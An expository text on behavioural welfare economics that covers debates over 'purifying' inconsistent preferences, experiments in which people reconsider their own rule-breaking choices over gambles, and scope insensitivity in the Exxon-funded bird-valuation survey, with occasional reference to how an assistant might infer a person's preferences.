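Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, even if economists don't literally believe this. They say the method assumes that people have an ability to form coherent preferences when errors don't get in the way, but that nobody has explained how this ability works. Joe takes the cake when it is at the front and the fruit when that is at the front, which psychologists can explain by saying that people give more weight to whatever catches their attention. Calling one of these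 choices correct adds nothing to the explanation.

To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he can follow that inclination without an error of reasoning. His choices could then depend on the display, as Joe's do.

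If a fully rational person must have complete preferences, SuperReasoner would have to settle on cake or fruit, arbitrarily if necessary, and stick to it. But the cafeteria manager would have no way to discover an arbitrary choice, and no good reason to regard it as what Joe really wants.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. The tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on the customer's judgment, but there is no such ranking of cake and fruit. They also have no objection to an adviser adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model, which they call regularisation, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered the person's real preferences.

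Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then it seems fair to say that he would prefer fruit if he were not making a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by supposing that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks life should have some room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he would have regretted that instead. Asking him in which situation he is his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

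Whether Hausman is right about a particular Joe depends on what that Joe regrets. If he regrets the cake wherever he is, including in the cafeteria, and never regrets the fruit, his own attitudes favour fruit. If he sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes the fruit, someone has to decide which regrets count.

Hausman also suggested eliciting people's preferences in unbiased conditions. Infante and colleagues point out that even two apparently fair methods can give conflicting results. For some pairs of options, people choose one when asked to pick between them, but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately.

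### Purification without an inner agent

Another defence relies on structural rationality instead of claims about psychology. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. On this view, her purified preferences are those of a coherent version of her whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. No mental process has to produce this version, so the objection to the inner agent does not apply.

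But purified preferences defined in this way result from a minimal repair, and more than one such repair may be possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He could become coherent by giving up either intention, and each repair changes one attitude. Giving up the aim of health might conflict with other things he wants, which would be a reason to keep it, but it might not.

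An inner agent would have had a single answer. Without one, a defender of the structural approach can break the tie with general knowledge about what is good for people, for example that health usually is. This is reasonable if purified preferences are only evidence of Joe's welfare, since other evidence can then count too. It works less well for an assistant that is supposed to find out what Joe himself values, because a generalization about people, rather than anything in his attitudes, breaks the tie.

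### Several permissible trade-offs

Johanna Thoma agrees that people often have no hidden coherent preferences, but thinks that economists can still rank some options. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) presents defenders of purification with a dilemma. If purified preferences already exist in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible in many cases. If they are only the preferences people would have if they were ideally rational, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't show that reading is a waste of time for everyone else.

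Thoma therefore starts from people's more basic desires. In an example from her short article on the same subject, she sometimes puts skim milk in her coffee and sometimes full-fat. She cares about both taste and health, but these desires are too vague to determine exactly how much taste is worth how much health. The setting on the coffee machine or a reminder to live healthily may decide which milk she chooses. Each choice can be a permissible way of trading off what matters to her, so neither has to be a mistake.

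An economist should then accept that there is no fact about which milk is better for her. But if she always chooses either milk over cream, the economist can still say that both are better for her than cream. This is how Thoma interprets the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who rank options only where a person's choices agree.

Thoma's view still allows corrections. If someone chooses skim milk because she misread the label, her choice doesn't show how she weighs taste against health, and an adviser can discount it. But Thoma presumes that a choice is permissible unless there is specific evidence of a mistake, and inconsistency alone is not such evidence. This presumption is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems reasonable for choosing milk, but it is harder to accept for a gambler who says he wants to stop, unless his own words count as evidence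 of a mistake.

### Three principles that come apart

Economists who want to respect people's choices can appeal to three principles. Here, a context is anything that influences a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the position of the cake.

Under normative individualism, one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context. Normative context-independence requires that what is better for her be the same in every context. Consumer sovereignty requires that whatever she chooses in a given context be better for her in that context.

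If a person's choices never change with the context, consumer sovereignty, context-independence and normative individualism all give the same ranking. But Joe chooses cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. By consumer sovereignty, cake is better for him in the first case and fruit in the second. Context-independence requires the ranking to be the same in both cases, so no ranking can satisfy both principles. Normative individualism doesn't settle the matter, because Joe chooses each option in some context.

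The main approaches to welfare differ in which principles they keep:

| Approach | Normative individualism | Context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only options on which choices agree | Kept | Kept | Kept, for those choices |
| Reconstruct error-free preferences | Intended, but doubtful | Kept | Given up |
| Fit a utility model to laboratory choices | Kept | Kept | Given up |
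| Expand people's opportunities | Kept | Given up | Kept |
| Measure pleasure and pain | Doubtful | Given up | Given up |

The first approach avoids the conflict by leaving Joe's options unranked. Reconstructing error-free preferences may fail to respect his choices if the economist, rather than Joe, decides which influences are errors. In the laboratory approach, the economist looks for the utility model that best explains choices made under controlled conditions, and treats departures from it as errors. This approach has a stronger claim to respect a client who has agreed to be advised on this basis.

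Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner agent, favours expanding people's opportunities. He would make sure that Joe can have either cake or fruit, without asking which is better for him. This respects all of Joe's choices, including those that a seller has manipulated. Another approach is to measure pleasure from moment to moment. This gives an answer even when choices conflict, but someone has to decide how to add the moments up, and Joe may care more about how he remembers his life.

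### Arrow's theorem for one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a single ranking can always satisfy several apparently modest conditions. His theorem also applies to combining one person's choices from different contexts, if we treat each context as a voter.

Suppose a person has a complete and transitive ranking of the same three or more options in each context. We want a rule that combines these rankings, whatever they are, into one complete and transitive ranking. If every context ranks one option above another, the final ranking should too. The final order of any two options should depend only on how the contexts rank those two, and no single context should always decide the result. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

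A majority vote among the woman's three moods produces a cycle, though it meets every other condition. Kemeny's rule produces a ranking, but its order of A and C depends on whether B is available.

An assistant can avoid Arrow's impossibility result in several ways. If her moods seldom conflict, a majority vote among them may give a coherent ranking. If the assistant could compare how strongly she feels in each mood, it would have information that Arrow's conditions exclude. It could also let one context decide, such as a quiet Sunday morning when she has time to think. She might reasonably want her calmer judgment to govern the rest, though in politics the same arrangement would be a dictatorship. But the assistant would need to know that she wants this in her other moods too.

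A weaker version of consumer sovereignty, called consumer autonomy, would avoid the need for a single ranking. Under it, an adviser may treat a person's choice as decisive only if the person knows about the irrelevant factors that influence it. Knowledge isn't always enough, since an addict may know what triggers a craving and still wish that it didn't. But before the cafeteria manager decides what Joe really wants, she can tell him that he always takes whatever is at the front and see whether he minds.

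## Do people settle the matter when shown their own inconsistency?

Researchers have shown hundreds of people their own conflicting choices, mostly between gambles, and observed how they responded, much as the cafeteria manager tells Joe about his habit and lets him respond. The results bear on whether people want to be consistent, whether they agree on which choice to change, and whether the same person would make the same change if the conflict came up in another form.

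### Savage's second thoughts

The statistician Leonard Savage made a version of independence a central rule of his theory of rational choice. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave him some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers broke that rule. In his 1954 book, Savage explained the problem using a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The person chooses between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4.

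| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people take gamble 1 because it makes them rich for certain. They also take gamble 4, because a 10 percent chance of the larger prize seems better than an 11 percent chance of the smaller one. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes. If those tickets are ignored, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Independence therefore allows choosing 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, but not 1 and 4. With the utility of nothing set at 0, preferring gamble 1 requires 0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000), and preferring gamble 4 requires the reverse.

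Savage had preferred gambles 1 and 4. After arranging the tickets this way, he saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. His own taste was for the sure $500,000, so he kept gamble 1, switched from 4 to 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Someone who liked risk more could accept his whole argument, keep gamble 4, and switch from 1 to 2.

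In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people choices like these, without real money. Those who broke the rule then read Savage's argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern.

Economists in Germany later repeated the test with 147 students, who received the outcome of one of their choices. At first, 60 students broke the rule and 87 followed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following the rule. But 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violators rose from 60 to 61. The students weren't simply obeying the experimenter, since Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did.

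The arguments did reduce one kind of violation. Before reading them, violators were divided fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite (gambles 2 and 3), which has no well-known defence. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators showed Allais's pattern. The students seem to have given up choices they couldn't justify, while many kept or adopted an inconsistency they had a reason for.

### Asking people which rules they accept

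None of these students had said beforehand whether they accepted the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules. Two were transitivity and independence. A third, irrelevant alternatives, was Chernoff's condition, under which adding an option should not reverse a choice between two others. The remaining three were:

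- Dominance: you pick the gamble that gives you the better chance of winning more, whatever amount "more" refers to.
- Branch independence: your choice between two gambles doesn't change when a part they share is replaced by something else.
- Consistency: if you pick A over B once, you do so every time.

Accepting a rule meant letting it determine a choice. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would get A rather than C. Someone who declined the rule would choose between A and C herself. Participants saw the rules as diagrams with coloured circles and knew only that the circles stood for gambles with prizes between $0 and $30. One randomly selected decision determined each person's payment, so accepting a bad rule could cost money.

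Participants might accept any rule an experimenter offers, or accept rules to save effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as one that gives C to someone who picks A over B and B over C. On average, about 85 percent of people accepted an ordinary rule and 11 percent a reversed one.

Participants then made 33 choices, many similar to ones that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The last four columns of the table break down the violations of each rule by percentage.

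| Rule | Accepted it | Of these, broke it | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 38 | 19 | 2 | 78 | 2 |
| Dominance | 90 | 85 | 49 | 21 | 29 | 1 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 43 | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
| Independence | 83 | 75 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 24 | 41 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Consistency | 85 | 46 | 13 | 0 | 79 | 8 |

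Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But accepting a rule did not make people better at following it. People who accepted a rule broke it at 30 percent of opportunities, compared with 24 percent for those who declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

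People who leave a conflict in place may still accept the rule. In one pair of gambles, A paid $9.75 with a probability of 85 percent, $9 with 5 percent and $1.25 with 10 percent. B paid $9.75 with 90 percent, $1.50 with 5 percent and $1.25 with 5 percent. Both offer a 90 percent chance of at least $9, but B dominates A because that prize is always $9.75 in B, and B's low prizes are better too. According to the appendix by Nielsen and Rehbeck, 59 people who had accepted dominance chose A, and 27 of them left the conflict in place after seeing it. It is hard to think of a reason for wanting A, so many of the 27 probably had not understood the comparison or did not want to spend more time on it. Fatigue may also have played a part, since people left 31 percent of conflicts in place at their first chance to revise and 40 percent at their last, although this increase could be due to chance.

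The transitivity figures include too few typical cycles to show how people respond to cycles in general, though they look encouraging for an assistant that wants to ask a person about hers. Of the 41 violations, 32 came from a list of choices between one gamble and various sure amounts, from $14 to $16.50. A person broke the rule there if, for example, she preferred $14.50 to the gamble and the gamble to $15. Since she presumably prefers $15 to $14.50, this is a cycle, but it looks more like a slip than a cycle among evenings out or job contracts does. Only nine violations involved three different options of the kind that usually produce cycles. In five of these, the person changed a choice to fit the rule, in two she dropped the rule, and in two she left the conflict unresolved.

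These figures also don't show which choice people thought was wrong. One test of independence offered $10 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $13.50, and then a 25 percent chance of $10 or a 20 percent chance of $13.50. The second pair is the first with all the chances of winning divided by four. Of the 37 people who had accepted independence but broke it here, 21 left the conflict in place, 4 dropped the rule, and 11 changed their choices to fit it. Those 11 could have chosen the $10 both times or the $13.50 both times. The published counts combine these two results, although they repair the inconsistency in opposite ways.

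### Does presenting the rules first push people towards them?

If people revise because a rule appeals to them, they should change their choices to fit an ordinary rule more often than to fit a reversed one. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data rule by rule and found clear evidence of this only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For the other four rules, the difference could be due to chance.

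The results for independence are especially weak. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment on that rule with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of violations, and to fit the reversed rule in 31 percent too. Some of those revisions must have been made because participants were willing to go along with whatever rule was on the screen.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The rule was accepted by 78 percent, but 51 percent accepted its reverse, which would give them the option they had just passed over. People who broke a rule they had accepted corrected, on average, 21 percent of their violations for the ordinary rule and 7 percent for the reversed one. So the ordinary rule has some appeal of its own, but people left most violations unchanged when given the chance to revise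 them.

Bayle and colleagues mention two explanations for why people keep violating independence. People may reject the rule, as the experiments with Savage's and Allais's arguments suggest. Or they may find it too complicated to notice their mistake, since independence, branch independence and dominance all involve mixtures of gambles. The $9.75 example supports the second explanation for dominance, but the online experiment is evidence against it for independence. That experiment also tested whether participants check an intuitive but wrong answer before giving it. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. If people kept violating independence only because they found it difficult, the more reflective participants should have moved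 towards it, but they didn't.

The reversed rules may also have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison, and only people who had accepted a rule got a chance to reconsider. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore left out the reversed rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let everyone revise everything, whether or not there was a conflict. Among 237 people in Bonn, 83 percent accepted dominance, 68 percent transitivity, 54 percent consistency and 40 percent branch independence. Most of these figures are far below those from Ohio. But the rules were also worded differently, and the consistency rule covered more cases, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the reversed rules mattered.

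Herweg and colleagues also chose gambles for which a person might have a reason to break the rules. One set used a single random draw to determine what all three gambles would pay:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone hates finding out that the other option would have paid much more. She may choose Q over P to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14, R over Q to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and P over R to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Her preferences form a cycle, and she can explain each of them. Like Maurice, who thought that staying at home was cowardly only if he could have gone to the mountains, she cares about what she turned down. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts in pounds, 21 of 100 people chose this way.

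Herweg and colleagues classified each person's violation of each rule as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the cases that fit either description, 70 percent were intentional. The share was 45 percent for dominance, 73 percent for transitivity, 75 percent for consistency and 91 percent for branch independence.

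Much of the difference between these results and those from Ohio comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues do the same, the intentional share falls to 13 percent for dominance, 43 percent for transitivity, 45 percent for consistency and 63 percent for branch independence.

Neither way of counting is clearly better. Leaving out everyone who declined a rule removes the people most likely to reject it. But declining a rule is weak evidence of rejecting it, because a person can agree with transitivity and still want to make her own choices. If she then leaves everything unchanged out of boredom, her violation counts as intentional. In 29 percent of the intentional cases, people had first accepted the rule and then dropped it, which is better evidence of a considered rejection.

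Together, the experiments give an assistant more reason to expect that people will want their preferences to satisfy transitivity than independence. But the Bonn results suggest that even for transitivity, the assistant should ask each person rather than assume.

### Would people hand their choices to a consistent chooser?

In an earlier version of the Bonn paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) ask whether people who break the rules would prefer to delegate their choices to someone who follows them. Accepting a rule in these experiments is a small act of delegation, since it means having choices made according to that rule. In Ohio, over 85 percent of people who broke a rule had accepted it. The Bonn figures imply that the share was 82 percent for dominance, 66 percent for transitivity, 53 percent for consistency and 43 percent for branch independence.

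These people agreed before seeing the gambles, and did not agree to any particular repair. Suppose the woman with the free evenings accepts the transitivity rule. If her assistant asks about A and B, then B and C, the rule gives her A rather than C. If it asks about B and C, then C and A, the rule gives her B rather than A. In each case, the rule overrides the preference the assistant hasn't asked about. She has asked for transitive choices, but the order of the questions determines which of her three preferences she loses.

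An assistant could avoid this by asking her about all three pairs, detecting the conflict, and letting her decide which preference to give up. This would serve her well if her decision were reasonably stable.

### Asking again some weeks later

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested something similar without presenting any general rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices, with the same investments shown in several formats. In one comparison, 25 percent of students chose a particular investment when they saw its risks in two stages, but 43 percent chose it when they saw only the overall probabilities.

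When a student's answers differed between two formats, the program showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two formats. If she said no, it asked which answer better represented her preference. She could also keep both answers or swap both. When her choices formed a cycle, the program asked her to rank the options, but she could refuse.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, conflicts between formats fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and cycles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of those possible. Students revised their answers in 46 percent of the cases where they saw a conflict. When the program showed them answers that already agreed, they introduced a difference in only 2 percent of cases, so they weren't changing answers merely because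 they were asked.

The rate of one kind of conflict did not decline, going from 13.9 percent at the start to 14.2 percent at the end. Some students invested differently depending on whether they had first chosen between a safe portfolio and a risky one. Benjamin and colleagues think this may be a real preference for some people, perhaps because a safe return they have turned down affects how they see later gains and losses.

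Students who revised an answer usually said either that their first choice had been a mistake (46 percent) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38 percent). In the first case, the procedure helped students express a preference they already had, but in the second, it helped form the preference it recorded. Among students who kept conflicting answers, 57 percent said that the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25 percent said that some of the options were equally good.

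Some revisions favoured the riskier option and others the safer one. The share of riskier choices rose by only about 0.4 percentage points with each stage of the procedure, and statistical modelling showed no systematic change in how much risk the students would accept. Both results would have shown a much larger shift if nearly all the students had resolved their conflicts in the same direction. An assistant that knew only that a student had given conflicting answers would therefore have had little basis for guessing which one she would keep.

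The cycles also came back between sessions. Students averaged 1.1 cycles, out of a possible three, at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end. When the second session began a few weeks later, they averaged 0.8, which fell to 0.2 by the end. Part of the fall within each session was automatic, because a student who agreed to rank the options removed any cycle among them by doing so.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared students' answers across the two sessions. Students made the same choice both times in 68 percent of cases before any revisions and in 72 percent afterwards. That increase is too large to be chance, and it suggests that the students were moving towards preferences of their own rather than tidying up their answers at random. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 73 to 78 percent.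 So even after two rounds of corrections in each session, these students chose differently the second time in more than a fifth of cases.

Some of those disagreements may be between options that a student liked about equally, in which case either answer would do. The rest matter for an assistant that asks the woman once which of her three preferences she would give up and then books a season ticket. She might answer clearly and sincerely, yet answer differently next month. If the assistant asked her again after a few weeks, with the pairs in a different order, it could find out whether she had a settled view or was deciding afresh each time.

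## Is insensitivity to numbers an error to correct or a value to respect?

Asking a person to reconsider works only if somebody notices that her answers conflict. Some conflicts are easy to miss because each answer looks reasonable by itself. The best-known case concerns what people will pay to save wild birds.

### The bird study

Ducks and geese migrating through the central United States sometimes land on ponds of waste oil and drown. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta a questionnaire about a rule requiring owners to cover the ponds with wire nets. The questionnaire explained that consumers would bear the cost through higher prices, and asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year. Each person randomly received one of three versions, in which the nets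 would prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. The versions also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", respectively, of the 8.5 million birds on the route.

Later writers usually report the average answers as $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 285 answers per group, and these varied so widely that the differences between the averages could be due to chance. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the true gap between the first and third groups is between −$21 and +$37. People may therefore have given the number some weight, but far too little to produce a hundredfold difference in their answers.

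This pattern is called scope insensitivity, and the survey method is called contingent valuation. Exxon paid for the study after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The state of Alaska also paid for a survey, which estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill (Carson 2012). Exxon and the state both had a stake in whether such answers are meaningful.

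Each person in the bird study was asked about only one number of birds, so nobody contradicted herself. But suppose a donor would say $80, $78 or $88 depending on how many birds she was told about. An assistant spending money on her behalf needs to know what the birds are worth to her.

### Five repairs

Suppose the assistant can join two projects on her behalf. The small one saves 2,000 birds a year and costs her $20. The large one saves 200,000 a year and costs her $200.

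| Repair | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents per bird, from her first answer | $80 | $800 | $8,000 | Join | Join |
| 0.39 cents per bird, from her second | $7.80 | $78 | $780 | Decline | Join |
| 0.044 cents per bird, from her third | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 | Decline | Decline |
| $78.60 for the cause, plus 4.7 cents per thousand birds | $78.69 | $79.54 | $88 | Join | Decline |
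| A curve rising about 5 percent with each tenfold increase | $80 | $83.90 | $88 | Join | Decline |

The first three repairs each keep one of her answers and replace the other two. The last two stay within $6 of all three answers, so neither requires treating any answer as a mistake. Together, the five repairs yield every possible combination of recommendations to join or decline.

The differences are even larger in a damages case. For every 100 million households, 2,000 birds are worth $8 billion a year under the first repair and $88 million under the third.

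The repairs that fit all three answers also have odd consequences. If the curve continues down to a single bird, that bird is worth about $68 to her and the next 1,999 together are worth $12. With the fixed sum, one appeal for 20,000 birds would raise $79.54, but ten appeals for 2,000 birds each would raise $787 if she paid the fixed sum every time. The assistant would have to decide what counts as one cause, and a fundraiser would gain if one cause were counted as several.

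All five also assume that her dollar amounts are roughly right. In another experiment, people first said whether they would pay a particular sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then named the most they would pay. The average maximum was $20.30 when the first sum was $5, and $143.12 when it was $400. Making her answers consistent with each other would not correct amounts that are this easily influenced.

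### The case for correction

The main argument for correcting her is about how people arrive at such answers. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) suggests that readers of the bird question imagine one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and name a sum that expresses how strongly they feel about it. The image is the same however many birds die. Kahneman and colleagues call this judgment by prototype, and they also find it in cases where nobody would defend it as a value. For example, when people look back on a painful experience, they largely ignore how long it lasted. Adding milder pain at the end can even make them judge the whole experience less bad.

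They also argue that the usual economic explanations fail. The sums are too small for people to have run out of money, and people's answers change little when they are reminded of other things they could spend money on. In one survey, residents of four western states offered only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. If a single area satisfied most of the public's demand for wilderness, there would be little reason to protect the others.

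Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, want surveys to pass an adding-up test. What a person will pay for two things together should equal what she will pay for the first, plus what she will pay for the second once she already has the first:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, given A).

The test allows for diminishing value. On the curve in the table, 2,000 birds are worth $80 alone but only about 2 cents if the other 198,000 are already safe, and that smaller amount plus the value of the 198,000 still equals the value of all 200,000. A donor who would offer another $80 for those last 2,000 fails the test.

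Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed the adding-up test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) later tested a bundle of water-quality improvements, and again the values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole. John Whitehead replied that this result depends on how one estimates the averages from weak data, and Whitehead (2024) still defends that conclusion.

But failing the test doesn't show what the right answer would have been. Diamond and Hausman think people fail it because they have no preferences about such goods, which would leave an assistant with none to recover. Kahneman and colleagues propose asking the public how important a problem is and having experts account for its size. Neither view supports multiplying the donor's $80 by a hundred.

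Yudkowsky comes closer to that in *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), an essay on the bird study and others like it. In one of his examples, a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees won far more support when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. He advises readers who want to be effective altruists to reason with the numbers instead of following their feelings about the oil-soaked bird. Ignoring the number is plainly a mistake by the standards of someone who wants to save as many birds as she can, but the essay doesn't show that every donor has that aim.

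Even a donor who values every bird equally can't pay a constant price per bird. At 4 cents each, saving all 8.5 million birds on the route would cost her $340,000 a year.

### The case for respect

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) suggested in *Valuing public goods* that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. They asked one group what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and another what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and staff. The two groups offered about the same. If a donor is paying for the satisfaction of having done her share, $80 may buy it whether the nets save 2,000 birds or 200,000, and she is not mistaken about what she is getting.

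Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that the payments measure what moral satisfaction is worth to people, not the economic value of the good, and they did not offer this account as a defence of the surveys. An assistant that accepts their account can leave the donor's $80 unchanged, but it can't report to a court that she values 2,000 birds at $80.

A payment can also have symbolic value. The donor may want to take a stand against letting animals die for lack of a net, and would want to even if it gave her no pleasure. The amount she gives then depends on how much the stand matters to her, and may depend little on the number of birds.

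The design of the bird study suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that some people may have answered with a fair share of the policy's cost. All three versions described the same 250,000 ponds and the same nets, so the policy would have cost the same however many birds it saved. Desvousges and colleagues found in their trial runs that people often tried to estimate the policy's cost instead of its value, and they added a sentence in bold type to discourage this. People who thought the birds worth saving but still answered with a fair share of the cost should have named the same sum whichever version they read.

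Diminishing value explains less, because it doesn't account for the $80. A donor who cares about the survival of the flocks, and not about individual birds, could reasonably think that losing 2 percent of the birds a year is hardly worse than losing a tiny fraction of 1 percent. But if none of the three losses threatens the flocks, that donor has reason to pay very little.

The evidence on motives is mixed. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a 1994 article in *Psychological Science*, found that a model of moral giving explains what people say they will pay for environmental quality, except when the payment is a tax. But Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments for *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, and the results mostly didn't fit the idea that people are making a contribution or paying for a warm glow. Baron and Greene favour an explanation based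 on which features of a question are most prominent. Bishop (2018) points out that similar effects occur with private goods and real purchases, where moral satisfaction is an implausible motive. So some insensitivity to quantity probably has nothing to do with values, even if some donors have symbolic reasons.

### When people do respond to numbers

The bird study is also an extreme case. Richard Carson, who worked on the Alaskan survey, reviewed the formal tests in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* (1997) and listed many in which people offered more for larger goods. He argued that insensitivity is a risk of poor surveys, not an inevitable result. A meta-analysis of surveys about visibility in American national parks, by V. Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne (1996), also found that people offered more for larger improvements. But a later review by Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found that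 a significant number of studies failed the test and others had mixed results.

Kahneman and colleagues dispute that some of the surveys show sensitivity to numbers. In one survey that Carson helped run, people offered more to help two kinds of fish and two kinds of birds than to help the fish alone. But the fish were obscure and the birds were bald eagles and peregrine falcons, so people may have cared more about the birds.

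Passing the test also requires only that people offer more money for a larger benefit. When Carson and a colleague varied the risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, the average offer roughly quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. In a British survey, tripling the number of road injuries prevented raised offers by 29 percent. Both results work out to an increase of 16 or 17 percent for each doubling of the quantity. If the donor's $80 for 2,000 birds grew at that rate, 200,000 birds would be worth about $220 to her, and the assistant should join the large project as well as the small one. Even someone who is sure that a curve is the right way to repair her preferences still has to choose which one to use.

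People usually respond more to numbers when they see several options at once, which psychologists call joint evaluation, than when they see one option alone, which is called separate evaluation. It is hard to know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot without another number to compare it with. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers on the bird study, wrote in the foreword to its 2010 edition that separate evaluation is a harder test than shopping, because shoppers can compare the alternatives.

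Joint evaluation doesn't produce a price per animal, though. Kahneman and Ritov told people about population declines of different sizes in different species, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would spend on each. A steeper decline raised the amount by about as much for a species people loved as for one they didn't. If people had multiplied the number of animals by what each was worth to them, it would have raised the amount more for the species they loved. They seem to have treated the size of the loss as a separate consideration, added to how they felt about the species.

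People can also reverse their ranking of two options when they see them together. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors how much moral satisfaction they would get from helping with each of two problems. When each problem was the first one people saw, damage to coral reefs averaged 3.54 and a cancer among the elderly 2.84. When each came second, and people had been told to consider both, the reefs averaged 3.24 and the cancer 4.18. Comparing the problems probably reminded people that they give human health priority over ecology. One could say this corrected an oversight, or that it replaced a judgment about reefs with a judgment about which cause matters more. As with the frames discussed earlier, someone has to decide whether to use the ratings made separately or those made in comparison.

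### Evidence that would separate error from symbolic value

The assistant could show the donor all three versions with her answers and ask whether she stands by them. If she says she hadn't taken in the numbers and wants to revise her answers, she has identified a mistake, though she still has to say which ones to change. If she says $80 is what she gives to causes like this, she has given a reason for keeping them. As in the experiments on risky choices, some people may change an answer just because someone draws attention to it, so the assistant should also point out a difference that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the nets, and see whether she changes her answers for that too.

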